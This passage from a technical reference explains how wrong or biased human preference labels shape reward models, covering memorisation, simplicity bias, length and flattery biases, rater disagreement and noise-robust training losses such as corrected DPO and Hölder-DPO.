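The damage from random answers is harder to explain by code length, since random labels contain nothing to learn. But this kind of training reinforces the model's own attempts rather than teaching it to predict the stored answers. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and training strengthens those that earn more than the group's average, in proportion to how many standard deviations above it they are. If one attempt in 16 matches a random answer by luck, its reward is almost four standard deviations above the average, so training strongly reinforces whatever reasoning led to it. This may be how random answers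 pushed the model below its starting point.

Zhu and Kang found similar harm from real human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Training on the uncorrected set of 600 lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% across five models.

### Learning the rule before the exceptions

Neural networks can memorise wrong labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes early experiments showing that standard networks can fit an entire dataset with randomly assigned labels. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that networks first learn simple patterns that hold across many examples, and later fit the labels that contradict those patterns.

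Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, followed this process in a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images. In one condition, they gave 40% of the images a wrong label, chosen evenly from the other nine digits. After five passes through the data, the network still gave the correct digit for 96% of the mislabelled images. Memorisation began around the twelfth pass and was half complete by the twentieth. By the 200th pass, the network reproduced 98% of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new images had fallen from a peak of 96.5% to 65.9%.

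In the two-part code, recording which labels are wrong and what their values are takes about 2.24 bits per image, or 134,000 bits in all. As with the slips in the running example, memorising these labels doesn't shorten the total code. But ordinary training counts only the bits for the noise, not those for the model. The network's 669,706 weights take more than 21 million bits to store at 32 bits each, so it has ample room to memorise the wrong labels. After five passes the network is close to the minimal sufficient statistic, and after 200 it is closer to the model that contains only the data. Stopping early therefore has an effect similar to a preference for simple models.

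Networks learn patterned errors sooner than evenly spread ones. In another condition, Baygorrea and Gomes replaced 40% of the labels with the next digit, so that a 3 became a 4. After a single pass, the network gave the wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled images, compared with 0.8% when the errors were evenly spread. It had partly learned the pattern "a 3 may be a 4" rather than memorising individual images, because it made the same mistake almost as often on images with correct labels. This agrees with the theory, in which patterned errors count as structure. However, the correct digit was still the most common label in every class, so a model with the lowest possible log loss on new data would have given it the highest probability.

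The network can even learn from labels that are all wrong. When every image had an incorrect label drawn evenly from the other nine digits, accuracy on new images fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The network had learned the one regularity left in the labels, that they were never the true digit. This regularity shortens the description of the labels by about 0.15 bits each, or 9,100 bits for the whole dataset. When the labels were random and could include the true digit, accuracy was 10.1%.

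Language models can also learn a rule while memorising exceptions to it. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained them on tasks such as addition with some wrong sums, for instance 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add and then memorised the wrong sums. By the end they got nearly all the new problems right and also reproduced nearly all the errors. So memorising random errors need not stop a model from applying the rule, although it clearly did harm in the digit experiment.

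Networks don't always learn correct labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks trained on arithmetic fitted the wrong labels first, and observed a similar order with handwritten digits. These networks used the whole dataset for every update, whereas most training uses small batches. The study's explanation is that wrong labels can produce a larger training signal per example, as surprising labels do in the reward model's loss. We can't predict the order from code length, because it compares finished descriptions, not the steps by which a learner reaches them.

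What a reward model learns from faulty labels depends heavily on how long it trains and how much of the model training can change. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites evidence that adjusting only a small part of a language model is more robust to 20% to 60% wrong labels than adjusting all of it, apparently because there is less capacity to memorise. A reward model trained for a single pass through the comparisons, as Nemotron-Cascade's was, has little opportunity to memorise random errors, but the experiment with neighbouring digits shows that one pass can be enough to learn errors that follow a pattern.

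### Simplicity bias

Neural networks tend to settle on simple functions, which researchers call **simplicity bias**. Part of this bias seems to be present before training. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) set the weights of networks at random and examined the resulting functions. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its estimated complexity rose. This resembles the weighting in Solomonoff induction. Training a network may therefore penalise complexity to some extent, even though the loss function has no term for it.

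This bias doesn't necessarily favour the intended rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues built datasets in which a simple feature and a more complex one both predicted the label. Networks sometimes relied entirely on the simple feature, even when that made them less robust. A reward model could likewise rely on length and ignore accuracy, since counting words is much easier than checking facts. This is the problem we saw earlier, where a crude rule scores best because the simplicity weight is too high.

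What counts as simple also depends on what the network already knows. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong language models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The strong models usually became more accurate than the weak ones, presumably because they already represented the task well and the labels only had to indicate which task it was.

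The results were much worse for reward modelling. When the strong model learned from weak labels to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people preferred, it typically closed only about a tenth of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on the original human labels.

Burns and colleagues also found that larger models agreed with their weak supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller models did. This seems to contradict the earlier inference that a stronger reward model may learn errors that look random to a weaker one, but the kind of error may explain the difference. To reproduce a weak model's mistakes, a strong model has to predict where the weak one fails, and the pattern of those failures could take a long description, whereas a human preference for long answers takes only a short one. The experiment therefore offers some hope that stronger models will avoid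 learning errors that come from a supervisor's limited ability, but much less hope that they will avoid learning biases that are easy to describe.

### Length, formatting and jargon

Reward models trained on ordinary preference data learn such biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models on pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to make it, for example, longer, vaguer or more flattering, then rewrote it again without that feature, so that both versions were rewrites. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

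The models disagreed with the majority of the human judges in 39.4% of cases across all features, and in more than 50% of cases for jargon and vagueness. The models preferred lists to ordinary prose in 89.5% of pairs, but the judges also liked lists, so they disagreed in only about 15% of those cases.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 comparisons from the models' training data. When only one of the two answers contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon.

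We calculate that a rule favouring lists saves 0.07 bits for each comparison in which the answers differ in their use of lists. If the rule takes 20 bits to describe, it is worth learning after about 280 such comparisons. The rule for jargon saves only 0.0056 bits per comparison, so it needs about 3,600. A large dataset could contain enough comparisons for both rules, and the code-length account predicts that reward models will pick up even the weaker pattern.

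The strength of the bias at first seems inconsistent with this account, because a model that only minimised log loss would reproduce a 54% tendency as a 54% probability. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the features' average correlation was +0.36 with the models' choices but −0.12 with those of the human judges, and they conclude that training turns subtle patterns in the data into exaggerated preferences.

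But the test records only which answer scores higher, not by how much. Suppose a reward model has learned exactly the 54.4% tendency, and two answers differ only in jargon. The model will score the one with jargon only 0.18 points higher, but it will do so every time, so the test will record a 100% preference. This could explain some of the apparent exaggeration. The difference between a slight and a strong preference matters less once developers optimise against the scores, because picking the highest-scoring answer also ignores the size of the gap.

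The direction of a bias depends on the data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of 171 words, and then with a version of the correct answer padded to 477 words. An older model did no better than chance on the answers of normal length but often chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to reject the correct answer when it was padded. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A preference for simple rules can't favour one direction over the other, because "shorter is better" is as easy to describe as "longer is better".

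All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with such a phrase, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues divide biases by how easily they can remove them. Deleting one or a few directions from the model's internal activity was enough to remove biases involving length, expressions of doubt and the position of an answer. Biases towards flattery and the style of particular language models were harder to remove this way. The number of directions isn't a description length, as the earlier example of the elephant showed, so the easily removed biases aren't necessarily errors with shorter descriptions. Flattery may instead be hard to remove because it overlaps with things that raters rightly value.

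Reward models' preference for flattery clearly comes at least partly from the labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an analysis in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preferences. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, as we would expect from a learner that minimises log loss.

RM-Bench measures how far style can outweigh content by presenting the same correct and incorrect answers in plainer or more elaborate styles. In the hard cases, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, and *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models do little better there than guessing. The reward model from the random-label experiment scored 0.862 on the easy cases and 0.418 on the hard ones when it trained on the original labels. Replacing a quarter of those labels at random changed its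 overall score by only 0.001. For this model, patterns already in the data did far more damage than the added random errors.

### Could working conditions shift the labels?

A shared error could come from raters' working conditions as well as from properties of the answers, such as length and flattery. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, especially when the prompt is about distress or loneliness.

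Their model of the effect is simple. Let $p_0$ be the probability that raters normally prefer one answer to another, $f$ the share of labels that come from raters under strain, and $\delta$ the change that strain makes to the probability. The reward model then learns from an average of

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

If 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. A reward model that fits this split exactly scores the comforting answer 0.12 points higher. With $\beta$ equal to 10 in the training objective described earlier, that would multiply the odds of such an answer by about 3.3.

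Adding raters doesn't remove the shift, and it may add less information than it seems to. If raters in the same team work under the same conditions, their judgments are partly copies of one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research, in which $n$ is the size of a team and $\rho$ the correlation between its members:

$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of raters by $D$ gives the number of independent raters who would be equally informative. With teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, $D$ is 20.9, so 1,000 raters are as informative as about 48 independent ones.

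Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values of $f$, $\delta$ and $\rho$ as illustrations, not from measurements of preference raters. There is evidence of psychological strain among people who do related work, mainly content moderators and those who label harmful material. It is not known whether the same conditions are common among preference raters, or whether strain changes their choices. It follows mathematically from the Bradley–Terry model that shifted labels produce shifted scores, but this applies only if the labels are actually shifted.

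On the code-length account, a pattern is worth learning only if it saves more bits than it takes to describe. A tendency of 53% saves only 0.0026 bits per comparison. If describing the comforting style and the prompts it applies to takes 100 bits, learning the pattern becomes worthwhile only after about 38,500 comparisons of that kind. A language model that already represents this style would need fewer bits to describe it, and therefore fewer comparisons.

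Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers will grow with exposure to distressing material. Only companies with records of individual raters can test this, and they would have to rule out other explanations, such as changes in the tasks raters receive over time. Outsiders can check whether models become warmer mainly on prompts about distress or equally on all prompts, but a company could also have deliberately trained its models to be warmer on prompts about distress.

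## Is disagreement between raters noise?

We have mostly assumed that all raters share one intended rule, so a label that conflicts with it is an error. But raters can also disagree because they hold different values, and a reward model trained on the pooled labels can treat those differences as noise.

### Two groups in the same data

The following calculation is original to this reference. Suppose 1,000 raters label comparisons on which people's values conflict, such as whether a model should refuse a borderline request. 700 raters follow one rule on every comparison, and the other 300 follow the opposite rule. No rater makes a mistake, and we ignore the bits needed to describe the rule.

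If each rater labels 20 comparisons, there are 20,000 labels. A learner that ignores who gave each label can do no better than predict the majority's answer with 70% confidence. Encoding the labels this way takes 0.881 bits per label, or about 17,600 bits in total, the same as if everyone followed one rule and made errors 30% of the time. A learner that records each rater's group needs 0.881 bits per rater, or about 880 bits, and can then predict every label.

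If each rater labels only one comparison, the pooled labels take about 880 bits, and so does the list of groups. We then can't detect the groups, because recording a rater's group is the same as recording that rater's only label.

With a second label from each rater, recording the groups gives the shorter description, because the pooled code doubles in length and the list of groups stays the same. If raters also slip 20% of the time, recording a rater's group saves only about 0.24 bits per label, so each rater must give four labels before the savings exceed the bits used to record the group. As with idiosyncratic errors, the learner has to know which rater gave each label.

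Code length can therefore reveal the groups, but not why they disagree. The 300 raters may value candour where the others value caution, or either they or the majority may have misread the instructions. The list of groups takes 880 bits in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same problem for one person rather than a population.

### Asking the same question twice

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous labels reveal little about a single comparison. The table shows three populations in which 70% of raters would choose the left output, with percentages we calculated from the paper's model.

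| Population | Two different raters disagree | One rater gives different answers when asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses left with a probability of 70% | 42% | 42% |
| 70% always choose left and 30% always choose right | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always choose left and 60% have no preference, so they choose at random | 42% | 30% |

With one anonymous label per rater, we see only the 70%. Repeating the question reveals how much of the disagreement is lasting. Let $m$ be a rater's average answer, counting left as $+1$ and right as $-1$. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

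$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(m)$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ and $D_{\text{same}}$ are the two rates of disagreement in the table, and $\mathrm{Var}(m)$ is the variance of $m$ across raters. If raters can also say that they have no preference, we can measure how common that is directly.

The proof assumes that raters judge the question afresh each time. A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat a slip and make it look like a lasting opinion. Saravanan and colleagues don't claim that lasting disagreement always reflects legitimate values, because idiosyncratic errors last too.

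### How a reward model combines the groups

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term **hidden context** for anything that affects raters' labels but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example. They prove that with unlimited data, and with every pair of outputs compared equally often, a standard reward model ranks outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count:

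$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible outputs, and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $a$ to $b$. An output scores well if it usually beats the alternatives, however small its advantage.

This rule can override even a majority. In one of their examples, 60% of raters value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer B is valued at 3 by 90% of raters, including everyone who likes A, and at 1 by the others. Everyone values answer C at 2.

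| Answer | Average value | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average share against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 65% |
| C | 2 | 40% | 10% | – | 25% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, and A has by far the highest average value. But the reward model gives B the highest score, because B beats C so often.

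Minorities with strong preferences can also lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The reward model learns to score that information lower, which slightly benefits the majority but badly harms the students who need the grant. If those students make up 20% of users, the pooled data look the same as they would with a 20% slip rate.

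More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because they don't show how much each rater cares. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone, and answer B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half. The vote is evenly split, and B's average value is 1. If B is instead worth 1 to half the raters and −3 to the other half, the vote is still evenly split, but B's average value is −1. No algorithm can distinguish these cases using only the raters' choices.

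*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that the time raters take to choose can supply the missing information. It assumes a drift-diffusion model, in which people gather evidence until it reaches a boundary and decide faster when their preference is stronger. It also assumes that all raters are equally cautious, so they share the same boundary, but a quick answer could come from a careless rater rather than a strong preference.

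The Borda ranking also depends on which outputs developers include in the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three answers and two equally large groups. Raising one answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher, even with unlimited data. In another example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary ranks first, although its average value is the lowest. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing two labels from the same user allows a partial correction.

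Pooling works when the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every output. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking then matches the ranking by average value. Random slips can meet this condition, but disagreement between two groups with opposite values doesn't.

### When raters disagree with themselves

The groups in these examples never change their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable people's moral preferences are by asking them which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, such as their number of dependent children and their years on the waiting list. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and passed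 the attention checks.

On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so most often when the comparison involved many trade-offs, and Keswani and colleagues argue from this that the changes are not just random noise. But the Bradley–Terry formula also predicts more random slips when two options are close, so the pattern alone doesn't rule them out.

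Better evidence of real change comes from models fitted to each participant's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Participants with relatively stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the study went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have grown tired or worked out what mattered to them. Developers would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness but learn from changes that reflect clearer priorities.

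Code length can separate a lasting change from scattered slips. Suppose a rater labels 100 comparisons and reverses their rule after the sixtieth. By our calculation, encoding the last 40 labels as slips takes 97 bits, while encoding when the change happened takes about 7. Code length can't distinguish a rater who reflected from one who got tired, because the change takes the same 7 bits to encode in both cases.

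This is a problem for the idea of a fixed intended rule. We defined that rule as the one raters' values support, so if their values change, the rule may change too. Developers then have to choose between the earlier values, the later ones or some combination, and they can't determine which from the labels. The study doesn't show how often raters' values change when they judge AI outputs, since its participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients.

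Discarding inconsistent raters can also change the majority's verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings of how harmful prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Developers can't assume that such a filter removes only noise, though Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

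### What all raters have in common

If slips and habits differ from rater to rater, developers might treat whatever all raters' labels have in common as the signal. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* offers a way to make this precise. In the post, a customer can point at an unfamiliar drink, ask for "one of those" and get what they expected because the customer and the bartender both look for the information that all drinks of that kind share. The application to raters is original to this reference.

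Let $x_i$ be the labels of rater $i$, and let every program read the comparisons $c$ for free. We look for a string $\Lambda$ that contains the shared information, and give each rater a remainder, $\phi_i$ or $\psi_i$, which together with $\Lambda$ reproduces that rater's labels. $\Lambda$ is a **natural latent** if it meets two conditions, where $\ell$ is the length in bits:

$$\text{Mediation:} \quad \ell(\Lambda) + \sum_i \ell(\phi_i) \approx K(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid c)$$

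$$\text{Redundancy:} \quad \ell(\Lambda) + \ell(\psi_i) \approx K(x_i \mid c) \;\text{ for every } i$$

Mediation requires $\Lambda$ to contain everything the raters share, because the joint description would otherwise repeat it. Redundancy requires $\Lambda$ to contain only what appears in every rater's labels. The post proves that if two strings meet these conditions, a short program can compute either from the other. Two developers who searched separately would therefore find essentially the same signal. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies a version for probability distributions and gives conditions under which one agent's concepts can be translated into another's.

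The approach separates a shared part from individual parts, which partly answers the earlier objection that the structure function gives no information about the inside of a program. Suppose 100 raters each label 10,000 comparisons with the 1,000-bit intended rule, and each slips on a different random 10%. One rater's labels take 5,690 bits to describe, and all the labels together take 470,000. The intended rule meets both conditions, and the slips go into the remainders. If each rater also has an unrelated habit, the habits go into the remainders too, even though ordinary MDL would learn them from this much data.

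A natural latent exists only if any information shared by two raters is also in every other rater's labels. If half the raters share a bias, $\Lambda$ must include it to satisfy mediation but exclude it to satisfy redundancy, so no string meets both conditions. The post acknowledges that a natural latent may not exist. Each rater must also provide enough labels that using the rule shortens the description of that rater's labels alone. For the 1,000-bit rule, this takes about 1,900 labels per rater, though a program that already contained relevant background knowledge would need fewer.

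The two opposed groups' labels contain almost the same information, because the opposite of a rule takes only a few more bits to describe than the rule itself. The natural latent is the rule without its direction, and each rater's direction goes into the remainder, so developers would learn what raters disagree about but not which side to take.

An error that all raters share passes the same test as a value they share. Suppose all 100 raters make the same 200-bit error. If $\Lambda$ leaves it out, each of the 100 remainders has to include it, which takes 20,000 bits instead of 200 and violates mediation. The natural latent is therefore the 1,200-bit rule that includes the error.

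Developers could drop mediation and keep only what is present in every rater's labels. This would remove the bias if even one rater lacked it, but it would also remove any value that the raters didn't all share.

### Averaging disagreement or keeping it

Averaging is most justified when raters understand the question the same way, already have stable views and can express them accurately. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that disagreement is then mainly random error, and that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably meet these conditions. Lasting disagreement can also be error. If experts and novices disagree about a medical answer, preserving both views would preserve the novices' mistakes. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy for everyone may be preferable where truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

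One argument for keeping disagreement is that it is common. *Diverging Preferences* found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref, a dataset with four raters per comparison, and in 24% of those in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out comparisons in which no rater had more than a slight preference. The researchers examined samples of these disagreements by hand. Mistakes in the outputs, which raters can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Different tastes in length contributed to 38% and 44%, respectively.

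The figures for length complicate our standard example of a shared error. Raters favour longer answers overall, but they often disagree about how much detail they want, so some who choose the longer answer may simply value detail. But the researchers chose to classify length as a matter of taste, and someone who thinks that padding fools raters could classify some of the same cases as errors.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that datasets should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake, because it reflects the variety of human values. They exclude errors such as misclicks and misread instructions, but admit that these are hard to tell from real differences in practice. Where a system must reach one decision, they suggest following courts, which issue a binding ruling by majority vote and also record the dissenting opinions. *From Ground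 Truth to Measurement* (2026) argues that raters may differ both in what they believe the right label is and in how consistently they express that belief, so allowing for different beliefs doesn't remove the need to deal with error.

Developers can use disagreement without deciding who is right. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without marking which was which. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of the pairs. A second model predicted a range of possible scores for each response, and ranking responses by the low end of that range reduced the figure to 13.4%. The second model's accuracy in judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.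 However, ranking by the low end penalises any divisive answer, even when the raters who object to it are mistaken.

Keeping each rater's labels also lets developers average them later, whereas they can't recover the groups from a dataset that contains only averages. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend releasing individual labels, as HelpSteer2's developers eventually did.

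## Which methods correct for rater error, and what does each assume?

Developers who have individual labels can estimate which raters are reliable, give suspicious labels less weight, or check the labels against better ones. Each method assumes something about which labels are wrong. In terms of a two-part code, this assumption restricts what the noise part may contain, so a regular error that doesn't fit there ends up in the reward model.

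### Estimating each rater's accuracy

Patient records contain mistakes, and often nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate without them. Observers who tend to agree with the rest are probably accurate, and answers from accurate observers are probably true, so we can estimate the error rates and the true answers together.

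For raters, suppose comparison $i$ has a true label $y_i$, and let $\pi_k$ be the share of comparisons whose true label is $k$. Rater $m$ gives the label $z_{im}$. When the true label is $k$, this rater answers $j$ with probability $\theta_m(j \mid k)$. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps of the fitting procedure. One step uses the current accuracies to estimate the true labels:

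$$p_i(k) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$$

The other uses those estimates to update the accuracies:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} p_i(k), \qquad \theta_m(j \mid k) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, z_{im}=j} p_i(k)}{\sum_i p_i(k)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons. We can start from the share of votes for each label and repeat the steps until the numbers barely change. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", but *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) points out that the quality of its solution is hard to judge in general.

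Suppose a rater with 90% accuracy chooses the left output, two raters with 70% accuracy choose the right one, and both outputs are equally likely to be better. The probability of these votes is $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.081$ if the left output is better and $0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.049$ if the right one is. The left output is therefore better with probability $0.081/0.130$, or 62%, despite losing the vote.

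We can't determine from the votes alone whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. If we swap every true label and change each rater's accuracy from, say, 90% to 10%, the model predicts the same votes. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner and reward function predict the same behaviour as the originals. Users of the method normally assume that raters do better than chance.

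### When raters make the same mistakes

The calculation multiplies the raters' probabilities, which is correct only if their errors are independent once we know the true label. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) expresses this as the assumption that a rater's answer depends on an item only through its true label. In preference data, a liking for longer answers violates this assumption because it causes errors only when the better answer is shorter.

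In our own extension of the example, the two weaker raters share all their mistakes, so the second vote adds no information. The left output is then better with a probability of 79%, not the 62% that the formula gives. If a third rater also shares those mistakes, the correct figure is still 79%, but the formula gives 41% and selects the wrong output.

The result is worse when we have to estimate the accuracies. The best rater agrees 66% of the time with the two raters who always agree with each other. Since the model attributes all agreement to the true label, it can fit two raters who never disagree only by treating both as perfect. It therefore estimates the best rater's accuracy at 66%, and the labels it infers are right 70% of the time, compared with 90% for the best rater alone. More comparisons would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

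Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this problem with nine language models from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences from each of three datasets, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the true label. On the main dataset, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. By the formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to teams of raters, nine such judges are worth

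$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72% of the items. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on this dataset, slightly worse than a majority vote. Across all the datasets, including one of preference comparisons, the best result from a stable method closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Weighting each model by its measured accuracy, which requires the true labels, hardly helped either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that language models share pretraining data and later training, so their errors need not follow the classical assumptions.

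Human annotators may do better. Kohli estimates that ten of them would be equivalent to four to six independent ones, but this assumes that annotators are interchangeable. The comparison also can't detect an error that most of the 100 people made, because it treats their majority answer as correct.

Some models also account for each item's difficulty. One of them, GLAD, gives rater $m$ a probability of $\sigma(\alpha_m \beta_i)$ of labelling item $i$ correctly, where $\alpha_m$ is the rater's ability and $\beta_i$ is higher for easier items. Even a capable rater is right only 50% of the time on an item with $\beta_i = 0$. A shared error would need a negative $\beta_i$, so that able raters are usually wrong. But the votes would look the same if $\beta_i$ were positive and the other output were better.

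### Correcting for a known flip rate

Often each comparison has only one label, so developers can't estimate each rater's accuracy. They can still assume an overall error rate and correct the loss for it. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) develops such a correction for **direct preference optimisation (DPO)**, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

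DPO reverses the solution to the training objective described earlier. That solution multiplies the old probability of each output by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, so we can recover the score from the change in probability:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

This omits a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when we subtract one output's score from another's. DPO puts these scores into the usual Bradley–Terry log loss and adjusts the language model directly.

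Suppose each label has flipped with the same probability $\varepsilon$. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss on the label we observe and $\mathcal{L}'$ the loss on the reversed label. The corrected loss is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L} - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a flip rate of 10%, the loss on the observed label gets a weight of $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$ and the loss on the reversed label gets $-0.1/0.8 = -0.125$. The true label is the observed one 90% of the time and the reversed one 10% of the time, so its average weight is $0.9 \times 1.125 - 0.1 \times 0.125 = 1$. The same calculation gives the false label an average weight of 0, so the expected loss is the same as with clean labels.

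Chowdhury and colleagues show that at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, training needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as it would with no flips. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

They tested the method by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. After they flipped 40% of 10,000 training labels at random, the corrected version of DPO got an average reward of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for the standard version. The correction also works for reward models. Training with a corrected reward model gave 0.94, compared with 0.78 for a standard one.

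These flips were random, as the theory requires. If raters share an error, the correction can make the model more confident in that error. Suppose raters choose the wrong output 80% of the time in some recognisable group of comparisons. The standard loss is lowest when the model gives that output a probability of 80%. By our calculation, the loss corrected for a 10% flip rate is lowest at 87.5%. Correcting for any other flip rate below 50% would still lead the model to prefer the wrong output.

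Developers also have to know the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it on held-back data. But as with the simplicity weight, labels from the same raters can't reveal errors those raters share.

### Losses that ignore surprising labels

In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) look for a loss under which a clearly wrong label has almost no effect. In robust statistics, a method is **redescending** if a data point's influence falls back towards zero as the point becomes more extreme. They prove that standard DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues' version and three other variants lack this property.

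Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, replaces the log loss. If the model gives the observed label a probability of $p$, the loss on that label is

$$-(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma} + \gamma\, p^{1+\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ controls how strongly training discounts surprising labels. With their default of $\gamma = 2$, the loss ranges only from 0 to −1, whereas the log loss has no upper limit. We calculated how hard one label pushes on the gap between the two scores:

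| Probability the model gives to the label | Standard DPO | Corrected for a 10% flip rate | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.049 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.375 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.049 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.0006 |

The flip-rate correction adds the same amount to every label's effect on the model, even when the label is wrong, and relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. Under Hölder-DPO, a label that the model considers 99% likely to be wrong has almost no effect.

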